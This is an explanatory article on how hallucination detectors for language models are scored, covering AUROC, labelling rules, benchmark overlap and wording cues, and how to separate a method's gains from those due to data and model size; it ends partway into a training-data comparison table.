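# Controls for showing that a gain in hallucination detection comes from the method and not from data or model size

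## How hallucination detectors are scored and what can raise a score

Hallucination detection is the task of deciding whether an answer from a large language model (a program that writes text one token, or word fragment, at a time) is false or lacks support in the material the user supplied. A detector scores each answer by how likely it is to be a hallucination. Researchers test detectors on benchmarks, which are sets of questions and answers with each answer labeled correct or hallucinated. A paper that proposes a new detector usually reports a higher benchmark score than a baseline, the method used for comparison. Papers on training models to hallucinate less follow the same pattern. In both fields, the higher score may come from the new method or from something that changed along with it, such as more training data or a larger model.

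### Two senses of hallucination

*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. A factuality hallucination is a claim that is false about the world, such as the wrong year for an event, whatever the source contains. A faithfulness hallucination is a claim that isn't supported by a source the model was supposed to use, such as a document to summarize, even if the claim is true.

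A true answer can be unfaithful to the text the model was given. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, but the model correctly answers 1998. If the model had answered 2001, it would have been wrong but faithful to the text. That would not count as a hallucination under the definition in *Lynx* (2024), which concerns answers drawn from retrieved documents. The same answer can therefore be labeled a hallucination on one benchmark but not on another, so a detector that does well on one may do badly on the other even if its design is sound.

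Some researchers reject the first sense. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the user's input or with the model's training data. In its example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo, although Paris has since held the 2024 games. *HalluLens* classes this as a failure of factuality and not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. The distinction matters in practice because newer documents can correct outdated knowledge, while invention needs other remedies. It is hard to apply, though, because outsiders can seldom search all of a model's training data, and *HalluLens* itself uses Wikipedia as a stand-in. Work on detection mostly keeps the wider sense, in which a hallucination is any output that is false or that the supplied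 source does not support.

### What each kind of detector needs

The cheapest detectors use token probabilities. At each step a model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and low probabilities on the tokens it actually wrote suggest that it was unsure. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer:

p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token L | all earlier tokens)

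A detector can multiply the probabilities of an answer's tokens and treat a low product as a warning. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that this makes longer answers look more doubtful, because every factor is below 1. If each token has probability 0.9, a five-token answer gets 0.59 and a twenty-token answer gets 0.12. Perplexity, a common alternative, averages over the tokens, which removes the direct penalty for length.

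Other detectors ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT checks whether the extra answers support or contradict the main one. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. SelfCheckGPT needs only text, so it works even on models available only through a paid interface, but it requires several extra generations for every question.

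A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers label answers as correct or hallucinated, record the activations for each answer, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. SAPLMA, a widely used probe from 2023, uses the last layer's activations at the last token of the statement, according to *MultiHaluDet* (2026). Probes run quickly once trained, but they need labelled examples and access to the model's internals. Detectors that don't use labelled examples are called label-free. Some of these also use activations, such as EigenScore, which measures how consistent the activations are across several sampled answers. Most methods based on token probabilities or repeated sampling are also label-free.

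The remaining family of detectors uses a judge model, a language model prompted or trained to decide whether an answer is correct or supported. A prompted judge can be a general model such as GPT-4o with instructions to return a pass or a fail. Lynx is a trained judge, made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 on 2,400 examples, each with a question, a source text, an answer and a label. *HalluScan* (2026) lists cost and a tendency to hallucinate as drawbacks of judges. A judge's hallucinations can also distort the scores of other detectors, because researchers use judge models to produce the labels against which they score those detectors.

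Most of these methods score a whole answer. A few score every token, which is harder. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that probes get lower scores when they have to locate the error than when they judge the whole response. Token-level and answer-level results therefore do not belong in one ranking.

### AUROC, with an example

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning that needs no curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen correct answer:

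AUROC = P(score of a hallucination > score of a correct answer)

A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

Suppose a detector scores two hallucinations 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each hallucination with each correct answer gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The hallucination scored 0.9 ranks above all three correct answers, and the one scored 0.4 ranks above two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

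AUROC depends only on the order of the detector's scores, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold above which the detector flags a hallucination, and it does not change merely because hallucinations are more or less common in the test set. Accuracy depends on both the threshold and how common hallucinations are, so an accuracy of 87% and an AUROC of 0.87 are not comparable.

AUROC does depend on the labels. If the answer at 0.7 in the example above is relabelled as a hallucination, every hallucination scores higher than every correct answer and the AUROC becomes 1.0. If the answer at 0.9 is relabelled as correct instead, only two of four pairs are in order and the AUROC is 0.5. The detector and its five scores are the same in all three cases. One changed label among thousands would barely change the AUROC, but a labelling rule, the procedure that marks each answer correct or hallucinated,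 can mislabel thousands of answers in the same way.

### Four benchmarks

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) separates benchmarks that measure how often models hallucinate from benchmarks that test detectors. Researchers often use the first kind to test detectors too.

- TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with true and false reference answers. Bang and colleagues found that some of its reference answers are wrong, and that its questions have found their way into models' training data.
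- *HaluEval* (2023) covers question answering, dialogue and summarization. ChatGPT wrote most of its hallucinated answers on instruction, and a filter kept the harder ones; human annotators also marked a set of ordinary ChatGPT responses.
- *RAGTruth* (2024) holds nearly 18,000 answers that models wrote from retrieved documents, with hallucinations marked by hand down to the word. According to *LUMINA* (2025), the answers come from six models, among them GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2.
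- HaluBench, which the Lynx developers built, has about 15,000 items from six datasets. For four of these, GPT-4o made the hallucinated answers by slightly altering correct ones.

HaluBench overlaps heavily with the other benchmarks. *Lynx* reports that 10,000 of its items come from the question-answering part of HaluEval and 900 from the RAGTruth test set. Gains on both HaluEval and the full HaluBench are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two.

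Who wrote the answers matters as much as how many there are. In a supplied-answer benchmark, researchers feed the model answers written beforehand, which some papers call teacher-forced. In a live-generation benchmark, the model under study writes the answers, which are then labelled. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a comparison of 22 detection methods, places TruthfulQA and HaluEval in the supplied-answer group and RAGTruth and HaluBench in the live-generation group. HaluBench does not seem to fit there, because its developers prompted GPT-4o or ChatGPT to write most of its hallucinated answers. RAGTruth is live only for the six models that wrote its answers. If a newer model processes those answers, a probe on its activations measures its reaction to text it did not write. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, avoids this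 by having each model answer the questions itself, but its labels come from GPT-4o-mini, whereas RAGTruth's come from humans.

### Scoring a model that should hallucinate less

Some methods change the model instead of checking its answers. Researchers may train it further on chosen examples, or steer it by adding a fixed vector to its activations as it generates text. They usually score these methods by the hallucination rate, the share of answers that are hallucinated, but a model can lower this rate just by declining to answer.

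A model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing more questions, without learning any new facts. Suppose a model attempts 100 questions and gets 60 wrong. After training, it refuses 50 of them, 45 of which it used to get wrong. It gets 15 of the other 50 wrong, so its hallucination rate among attempted answers falls from 60% to 30%, but its correct answers also fall, from 40 to 35. Measured as a share of all 100 questions, the hallucination rate falls even further, from 60% to 15%.

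Bang and colleagues guard against this by reporting false refusal and correct answer rates alongside the hallucination rate. The results below are for two releases of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model on their short factual questions, which are drawn from Wikipedia.

| Model | Questions refused | Hallucinated, of those attempted | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 37% | 30% |
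| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 50% | 40% |

The newer model is worse if we look only at the middle column, but it also answers a third more questions correctly. Users may want a model to refuse when it is unsure, and Bang and colleagues count refusal as a proper way to reduce hallucination. But lowering the hallucination rate while refusing more often is a different achievement from lowering it at the same refusal rate.

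Detector scores also depend on how refusals are treated. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of label-free detectors, counts refusals as hallucinations, while Li and colleagues exclude them. Counting them as hallucinations would raise the score of a detector that merely recognizes how refusals are phrased, and excluding them would remove that gain.

### What a method contributes

The contribution of a method is a counterfactual quantity: the score with the method minus the score without it, all else equal. Write S(m, c) for the score of method m under conditions c, where c covers the data, the base model, the labels and everything else apart from the method. The contribution of a new method under conditions c is

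S(new, c) − S(old, c)

Papers often set a new result beside an older published one, and the conditions have usually changed in between, from c to c′. The difference then has two parts:

S(new, c′) − S(old, c) = [S(new, c′) − S(old, c′)] + [S(old, c′) − S(old, c)]

The first bracket is the method's contribution, and the second is what the old method would have gained from the new conditions alone. Suppose an older detector reached 0.75 on a small model and a new one reaches 0.82 on a large model. If the older detector reaches 0.80 on the large model, the method accounts for 0.02 of the 0.07 gain and the model for 0.05. Calculating this split takes more than the two published scores, because someone must also run the old detector under the new conditions to get S(old, c′). A matched comparison changes only the method and keeps data, base model, labels, computation and tuning effort equal. An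 ablation applies the same idea inside one system: researchers remove or replace one part and measure the change.

A method's contribution can depend on conditions such as the amount of training data. If a new probe beats the old one by 0.02 with a thousand labelled examples and by 0.06 with ten thousand, the additional 0.04 is an interaction, a gain that appears only when the method and the data change together. Measuring it requires a factorial design, which tests every combination of method and data size.

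Li and colleagues, who list the settings in which 16 detectors first appeared, also note that a gap between published results may come from the detector but may equally come from the model, the tasks, the way the model generated its answers or the evidence available to the detector. SelfCheckGPT was tested on biographies written by GPT-3. HaloScope was tested with Llama 2 and the older OPT models on four question sets. A newer probe called ICR was tested with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 on four sets, only one of which HaloScope had also used. Li and colleagues' own results show how much conditions can affect scores. Perplexity requires no training, yet its AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B is 0.83 for tool-use tasks and 0.64 for summaries, and on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B the tool-use figure falls to 0.66.

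Besides the base model and the task, at least six other things may differ between two reported scores.

Training data and labels are the first possible source of a higher score for any trained detector. The 70-billion-parameter version of Lynx reaches 87.4% accuracy on HaluBench, compared with 80.1% for the Llama 3 model it was trained from. Comparing a detector with its own base model is good practice. But all four sources of Lynx's training examples also supply examples to HaluBench, and its developers used the same kind of GPT-4o alterations to create hallucinated answers for both training and testing. Training on those alterations may explain part of the gain.

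The same detection method can use different amounts of computation at test time in different papers. Li and colleagues compute semantic entropy from five sampled answers per question, while *The Illusion of Progress* uses ten.

Many papers label an answer correct if its word overlap with a reference answer exceeds a cut-off, but the cut-off varies. Santilli and colleagues found 0.5 in several papers and a range from 0.1 to 1.0 in others, and *The Illusion of Progress* uses 0.3 for the same overlap measure. An answer with an overlap of 0.4 is therefore correct if the cut-off is 0.3 but a hallucination if it is 0.5. Answer length can also affect both the labels and the detector. If long answers lower the detector's confidence and also fail the overlap test more often, length is a confounder, meaning that it creates a false link between the detector's score and the label by affecting both.

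If different writers, human or machine, produced the correct and the hallucinated answers in a test set, the two groups may differ in style. A detector can then separate them by style alone, without assessing whether they are true. Researchers check for this with a trivial baseline, a detector that uses only a surface feature such as answer length or word overlap.

Tuning effort is harder for readers to see. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.741 for activations taken at 20% of the model's depth and 0.898 at 85%. Searching for the best layer for a new probe while leaving the older probe at its default could produce a sizeable gain from the search alone.

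A score can vary by chance with the choice of test items and with the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as data order, initial weights or sampled answers. In the same comparison, the 95% confidence interval around an AUROC averaged ±0.024. Most of the test collections had about 500 items before they were split into training and test data.

Researchers disagree about how much of the reported progress these alternatives explain. Some attribute many of the gains to measurement flaws, such as poor labelling rules and telltale wording. Others credit data and scale, and argue that older methods would have achieved most of the same improvement with the same examples and models. A third group holds that method design matters, and that some gains persist when everything else is equal.

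## The view that labelling rules and benchmark wording explain many gains

Some researchers attribute many of the reported gains to measurement flaws, namely labelling mistakes that favour one detector over another and wording that reveals which supplied answers are false. Either flaw can make a new detector score higher than an old one even if it is no better at telling true answers from false ones.

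### When labelling errors favour a detector

Santilli and colleagues start from the definition of AUROC. Let g be the detector's score for an answer, with a higher score meaning more doubt, and let h be 1 if the answer is really correct and 0 if it isn't. Then

AUROC = P(g_i < g_j | h_i = 1, h_j = 0)

Here i is a randomly chosen correct answer and j a randomly chosen incorrect one. Researchers seldom know h for thousands of answers. They have ĥ, the label that their rule assigns, so what they compute is

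measured AUROC = P(g_i < g_j | ĥ_i = 1, ĥ_j = 0)

The two quantities are equal if the rule makes no mistakes. If it does, the effect depends on whether the mistakes are related to g.

Suppose they don't. The correct answers that the rule wrongly fails then get the same spread of detector scores as the other correct answers, and likewise for the incorrect answers that it wrongly passes. Let a be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers marked incorrect that really are incorrect. The formula that Santilli and colleagues derive for this case has four terms, but it simplifies to

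measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.7. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 then has a measured AUROC of 0.71, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.64. Both scores fall and the gap between them shrinks, but the better detector still ranks higher. Random labelling errors preserve this ranking whenever a + b is greater than 1 and the test set is large enough. The derivation in the paper's appendix shows that the measured score is pulled toward 0.5, so the main text is too generous in calling it unbiased in this case.

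The ranking of detectors is no longer reliable if something in the question or the answer affects both the detector's score and the rule's mistakes. Length is the main example in the paper. Rare words are another, because they can make a model less certain and also reduce an answer's overlap with the reference. A detector's measured AUROC is too high if it gives its highest hallucination scores to answers that the rule wrongly marks as incorrect, and too low if it gives those answers its lowest scores. The error therefore differs between detectors, and collecting more test items does not remove it.

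Suppose a model writes 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each group are correct. A detector that looks only at length gives all long answers one hallucination score and all short answers a lower one. With true labels, its AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance. Now suppose the labelling rule wrongly marks 25 of the 50 correct long answers as hallucinated and makes no other mistakes. There are then 75 answers labelled correct (50 short, 25 long) and 125 labelled hallucinated (50 short, 75 long), which makes 125 × 75 = 9,375 pairs. The detector ranks 75 × 50 = 3,750 of these pairs correctly, because the hallucination is long and the correct answer is short. In another 4,375 pairs both answers have the same length, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUROC rises to (3,750 + 2,187.5) / 9,375, or about 0.63.

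The same labels also lower the AUROC of a perfect detector. It scores all 100 real hallucinations above all 100 correct answers, but 25 of those correct answers are now labelled as hallucinations. If it orders the correct answers at random among themselves, its AUROC drops from 1.00 to 0.90, and its lead over the useless length detector shrinks from 0.50 to 0.27. If the rule had failed 25 correct answers regardless of length, the perfect detector would still have dropped to 0.90, but the length detector would have stayed at about 0.50.

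Word-overlap rules can label a correct answer as a hallucination because they penalise extra words. The most common one, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision is its length divided by the number of words in the answer. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two. In an example from *The Illusion of Progress*, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813". The model replies with a twelve-word sentence that names Jane Austen and ends with the right year. One word matches, so recall is 1, precision is 1/12 and F1 is 2/13, or about 0.15. With a cut-off of 0.3, this correct answer is labelled a hallucination.

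An answer of n words that contains a one-word reference scores 2/(n + 1), so a correct answer fails once it reaches six words. A wrong answer can also pass, as "23 episodes" does with a score of 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

Santilli and colleagues then tested whether such mistakes change real comparisons. They scored eight detectors under seven labelling rules, on four question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA) and four models of about 7 billion parameters each. Some rules measure word overlap, some compare embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and some use a judge model. The detectors' ranking changed with the rule, most of all for whole-answer probability, perplexity and the probes. Detectors that used only length were competitive under the overlap and embedding rules but came last under the judge models.

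A changed ranking doesn't show which labelling rule is right, so the researchers had four people label each of 450 randomly sampled answers, 150 from each of three question sets. The judge models agreed best with the human labels, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1.0, which requires the answer to contain the whole reference in order but ignores extra words. These rules also produced more stable rankings than the others, as the theory predicts if their remaining errors are small and mostly unrelated to the detectors' scores. The embedding rules did little better than plain word overlap, so a rule designed to compare meanings isn't necessarily reliable.

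A badly placed cut-off can also give nearly every answer the same label, and the best cut-off varies with the task and with how wordy the model is. A researcher who applies a value from the literature to a new model can therefore introduce the length effect they want to avoid.

The human check is limited because one model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote all 450 answers. The annotators were also told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so an error in the reference would carry over into the human labels. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same language model as judge and as part of the detector could inflate the detector's score, although they expect the effect to be small because judges make fewer errors. They also suggest that a judge and a detector that asks a model to state its confidence may both respond to vocabulary or writing style. No experiment in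 the paper measures this.

A trained probe can also learn a length bias from its labels, even if nothing in its design depends on length. If the labelling rule marks long answers as incorrect, the probe can learn to flag long answers, and it will then score higher on test labels made with the same rule. More training data would make the probe better at copying the rule.

### Relabelling the same answers

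*The Illusion of Progress* gives the largest figures in support of this view. Its experiments use Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. Each model wrote one main answer per question, plus ten more varied answers for the detectors that need them. The researchers then labelled the main answers twice, once with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, while keeping the detectors and their scores the same.

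The gap was widest for Mistral on NQ-Open when the prompt had no example answers. In the table, eRank and LogDet measure how spread out the model's activations are, and length-normalized entropy averages the model's uncertainty per token over several answers.

| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with judge labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | −0.247 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | −0.204 |
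| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | −0.268 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | −0.107 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | −0.073 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | −0.120 |

Semantic entropy ranks fourth with ROUGE labels and first with judge labels. The score for answer length alone, which isn't in the table, falls from 0.934 with ROUGE labels to 0.634 with judge labels.

The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, whose score falls from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage divides the fall by the lower score. Readers will usually take a drop to be a share of the starting value, which would make it 31%. The paper is also inconsistent: when EigenScore's average on Mistral falls from 0.817 to 0.656, one table gives a drop of 24.4% and another gives 19.7%, because the second divides by the higher score. Neither way of calculating the drop is very informative when a score of 0.5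 means guessing. Measured from 0.5, perplexity's advantage falls by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

ROUGE marks 7.8% of Mistral's answers on NQ-Open as correct, and the judge marks 39.0%. ROUGE must therefore reject at least four fifths of the answers that the judge accepts, compared with a quarter of the correct answers in the invented case above. Mistral tends to reply in sentences, whereas the references are a few words long.

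Adding five example questions with very short answers to the prompt brings the ROUGE and judge labels closer together. For Mistral on NQ-Open, ROUGE then passes 20.9% of answers and the judge passes 35.8%. Perplexity's score falls from 0.804 with ROUGE labels to 0.632 with judge labels, a smaller drop than without the examples. For Llama, the same examples bring the two pass rates to 28.1% and 29.2%, and perplexity's average score over the three question sets is 0.783 with ROUGE labels and 0.784 with judge labels. The damage from ROUGE thus seems to depend on how much a model's answers differ in form from the reference answers, so papers that used ROUGE on short answers may have little to correct.

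In a further experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without adding information. On NQ-Open the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. Because the claims stayed the same, the evaluation is clearly measuring something besides hallucination.

#### From inflated scores to false gains

A flawed labelling rule inflates gains only if it raises some detectors' scores more than others'. If it raised every score by the same amount, the difference between an old method and a new one would stay the same. *The Illusion of Progress* gives an example of uneven effects with eRank, a hallucination measure that the researchers adapted. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, eRank beats semantic entropy by 0.089 with ROUGE labels but loses by 0.051 with judge labels. If the researchers had used only ROUGE, they could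 have reported a new method with a sizeable gain over a well-known one. They instead present eRank as a negative result that shows how ROUGE can mislead people who develop detectors.

EigenScore shows the same reversal. Averaged over the three question sets, with no examples in the prompt, it beats semantic entropy by 0.012 on Llama and 0.035 on Mistral when answers are labelled with ROUGE. With judge labels, it loses by 0.074 and 0.056. According to Santilli and colleagues, the paper that introduced EigenScore labelled its answers with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.5 and with an embedding rule. The reversal is a good reason to relabel those answers before relying on the original gain, although it doesn't prove that the gain was false, since the models and baselines were different.

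Answer length can't fully explain how scores change when the judge replaces ROUGE. EigenScore correlates more strongly with length (0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral) than semantic entropy does (0.44 and 0.63), and it also loses more from the switch, which is consistent with a length effect. But perplexity has the strongest correlation on Llama, at 0.84, and its average there rises slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725. LogDet correlates only weakly with length on Mistral, at 0.31, yet its average falls by 0.134. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy for Llama rises from 0.769 to 0.832 with judge labels, so ROUGE had understated its performance.

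Perplexity's AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral under ROUGE labels is also odd. Perplexity falls as Mistral's answers get longer (the correlation is −0.42), and ROUGE tends to fail long answers, so high perplexity should be a poor warning sign under these labels, possibly worse than guessing. None of the detector AUROCs in the paper is below 0.5, even for detectors that are close to guessing. One possible explanation is that the researchers reversed a detector's scores wherever that raised its AUROC, though the paper doesn't mention this. If they did, the labels helped to choose each detector's direction, and 0.852 would mean that low perplexity predicts failure under ROUGE. That would still support the claim that ROUGE labels reward detectors that track length, but it would make 0.852 a poor estimate of how well perplexity works in ordinary use.

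The results come from single runs. A fall of 0.27 over 3,610 questions is too large to be due to chance, but the gap of 0.009 between eRank and EigenScore with judge labels is too small to show which is better.

The evidence that the judge is right and ROUGE is wrong is also weaker than it first appears. Three annotators checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. Agreement with their labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE. But the researchers chose the 200 answers to include many on which the two rules disagreed, so these scores can be far from those on ordinary answers, and ROUGE would probably do better on a random sample. (The appendix describes the whole sample as disagreements. The rules must have agreed on some answers, though, because both caught 95.7% of those that people marked as hallucinated.) The judge also made mistakes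 on this sample, since the annotators considered about a quarter of the answers it flagged to be correct.

The random sample of 450 answers that Santilli and colleagues collected is better evidence on this point. It comes from a different model and judge but supports the same conclusion. Together, the two checks are good reason to prefer a judge model to ROUGE F1 on short factual questions. Neither covers summaries or long answers, where people find it harder to agree on what is correct.

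Another objection is that length may be a real sign of hallucination, in which case a detector that responds to it isn't simply exploiting a flaw. The published version of *The Illusion of Progress* reports an experiment on this, in which a model was asked the same questions with instructions to answer at different lengths. The share of correct answers was 69.7% with the concise instruction and 60.4% with the verbose one. With the concise instruction, incorrect answers were on average more than twice as long as correct ones (65.7 against 29.5). With the verbose instruction, the average lengths were almost the same (197.1 and 196.9).

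Longer answers contain more claims that can go wrong, and a model may follow the instruction more easily when it knows the answer. Length therefore carries some information about whether an answer is correct, which is why it still reaches 0.634 with judge labels on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. But that information depends on the prompt and can disappear when the prompt asks for long answers, in which case a detector whose advantage comes from length would lose that advantage.

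### Telltale wording in supplied answers

Better labels don't help if the wording of the test items reveals the answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that this happens in four widely used collections: HaluEval, TruthfulQA, MedHallu (medical questions) and a set of legal questions. They say each prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer, so a probe on the model's activations can pick up differences in wording between the two without using anything the model knows about the facts.

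The claim is plausible for HaluEval, because its correct answers are existing references and ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated ones. *HaluEval* describes the two kinds as highly similar, but answers that look alike to a reader can still differ in ways a classifier can use, such as length or recurring phrases. *The Illusion of Progress* found independent evidence of at least one such cue, since hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer than correct ones.

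Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detection methods across 12 models and six collections, including RAGTruth. They ran all 22 methods on just one model, Llama 3.3 70B. They ran only a handful of methods on the other eleven models, using two collections, TruthfulQA and HaluBench.

To measure the effect of wording, they built a control that uses only text, not the model's activations or probabilities. It turns each answer into a list of word counts, with rare words counting for more, and computes the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 0 for answers with no words in common and 1 for answers with the same words in the same proportions. The control reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They treat a detector's score as suspect unless it is at least 0.05 above the control's on the same collection.

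Their second test used their own probe, DRIFT, which measures how activations change between the network's upper layers. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 with supplied answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the benchmark's questions. They attribute most of the original score to the way the benchmark presents its answers.

If both results hold, a score of 0.96 on HaluEval is very little evidence that a method can detect hallucinations in real use. A gain from 0.90 to 0.96 could mean only that the new probe is better at spotting ChatGPT's style. This would also explain why probes that score high on such benchmarks might do worse elsewhere. But the paper that reports these two results has problems that make both numbers hard to trust.

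### Checking the comparison against its own tables

The control's formula, as printed, is

control score = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer))

where tfidf stands for the weighted word counts. To compute it, one has to know already which answer is the hallucination. It also gives one number for each pair of answers, whereas AUROC needs a separate score for each answer. If both answers in a pair received the same number, the hallucinated and correct groups would have identical scores and the AUROC would be exactly 0.50. If the control instead compared each answer with the reference, a correct answer that *is* the reference would score a perfect 1, and the AUROC would be close to 1.0 on any collection built that way. Neither reading obviously produces 0.98 on one collection and 0.71 on another. The actual code may do something sensible, such as training a classifier on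 the words of single answers, but the paper doesn't describe it.

The reported results for the control also conflict. The paper states that the control scores at chance, about 0.50, on live-generation benchmarks. But for the two live benchmarks, its results table gives 0.77 on HaluBench and no value for RAGTruth. The researchers also use the 0.77 to calculate DRIFT's lead of 0.144 on HaluBench, so it isn't a misprint.

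Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text and table conflict in a similar way on RAGTruth. They write that all 22 methods score between 0.43 and 0.57 and present the benchmark as unsolved, but their table lists 0.78 for a probe that uses how much activations vary across ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for a method called PRISM. The 0.78 matters more because, if it is right, one method detects hallucinations on RAGTruth fairly well and the benchmark isn't unsolved. The table's best-score row lists 0.57 instead of 0.78.

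The sampling temperature may explain some of the low scores. According to the appendix, all text was generated at temperature 0, which makes the model always choose its most probable token. Ten answers to the same question would then be nearly identical. SelfCheckGPT, EigenScore (which appears in the paper as INSIDE) and the variance probe all rely on differences between sampled answers, so they would have almost no variation to measure. According to the methods section, however, the samples were random. Until this discrepancy is resolved, the near-chance scores of these methods are weak evidence against them.

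DRIFT's scores also change from table to table. On MedHallu it scores 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in the table meant to verify them. On HaluEval it scores 0.96 and 0.91 in those tables, but 0.64 in a table on transfer between datasets, where it was trained and tested on HaluEval with supplied answers. This makes the live test harder to interpret, because DRIFT's 0.62 on live answers is only slightly lower than that 0.64.

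Even if we accept 0.96 as the right starting point, the live test changed more than the wording. The model wrote new answers, which needed new labels, and the paper doesn't explain who or what labelled them. A poor labelling rule would also pull the AUROC toward 0.5, as the formula for random errors shows. The model's own mistakes may also be harder to detect than ones ChatGPT invented on request. The fall of 0.34 combines any effects of the wording, the labelling and the type of mistake.

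The rule for flagging suspect scores is applied inconsistently. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT's score of 0.73 is only 0.04 above the control but isn't flagged. On HaluEval, its score of 0.96 is below the control and isn't flagged, although a variant that scored 0.95 is. The main text also lists TruthfulQA as a dataset with supplied answers, while the appendix lists it as one with answers generated live.

A deeper problem is that the HaluEval results don't support the conclusion that these flaws explain much of the field's progress. Only six of the 22 methods score above 0.85 on HaluEval. Five are the researchers' own designs, and the sixth is HaMI, a published probe that they reimplemented. Fifteen of the others score 0.58 or less, including SAPLMA, HaloScope and SelfCheckGPT. Telltale wording can't have inflated the scores of detectors that failed to use it. If those detectors did better in their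 original papers, the reason must be something else, such as the labels, the models, the prompts or the reimplementation. The results show that some probes may exploit wording, but not that most published detectors owe their scores to it.

### What HaluBench contains

Hussain and Kantarcioglu base their main positive finding on HaluBench, where both DRIFT and SAPLMA reach 0.91. ChatGPT or GPT-4o wrote most of HaluBench's hallucinated answers after being instructed to produce them, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the benchmark's answers as freely generated and its labels as an automatic judge's verdicts. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) lists four datasets released with Lynx: CovidQA, PubmedQA, DROP and FinanceBench.

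About two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu discard as contaminated. This helps explain the control's score of 0.77. HaluBench is a better test than HaluEval in one respect, because each item contains a single answer, but most of its hallucinated answers still come from a different writer than the correct ones.

SAPLMA's scores of 0.54 on HaluEval and 0.91 on HaluBench are also hard to reconcile. Two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval. In a proportional sample with hallucinated and correct answers spread evenly over the sources, 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of the pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer would come entirely from HaluEval. If SAPLMA ordered 54% of those pairs correctly, it could score at most 4/9 × 0.54 + 5/9 × 1, or about 0.80, even if it ordered all the remaining pairs correctly. Either the 500 items that the researchers drew from HaluBench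 were not a proportional sample, or SAPLMA does much better on the same HaluEval answers when they appear one at a time. In the second case, the prompt format would explain much of the gap between the two scores.

RAGTruth isn't a live test for Llama 3.3 70B either, because older models wrote the answers in the dataset. In a live test, Llama 3.3 70B would have to answer the RAGTruth questions itself, and people would have to label those new answers.

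## The view that data and model size explain most gains

Other researchers accept that detectors and models have improved, but attribute most of the gains to better training data and larger models. They expect the method term to be small and the changed-conditions term to be large in the formula that splits the gap between a new result and an older published one.

The evidence comes from experiments that keep the method fixed and change the data or the model, and from experiments that do the reverse. The experiments on detectors are small. Those on training methods are much larger, but the largest tests mathematics rather than hallucination.

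### One detector, several training sets

The simplest test is to train the same detector on several datasets and score each version on the same answers. Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* with T5-base, a small language model with 223 million parameters. Their test set held 312 replies GPT-4 wrote in conversations that came with supporting facts. Hired annotators judged whether the facts and the earlier conversation fully supported each reply.

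The metric was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and supported replies. The F1 for hallucinated replies combines precision (the share of flagged replies that are hallucinated) with recall (the share of hallucinated replies that the detector flags).

| Detector | Training data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base | FADE: human replies with altered entities | 0.625 |
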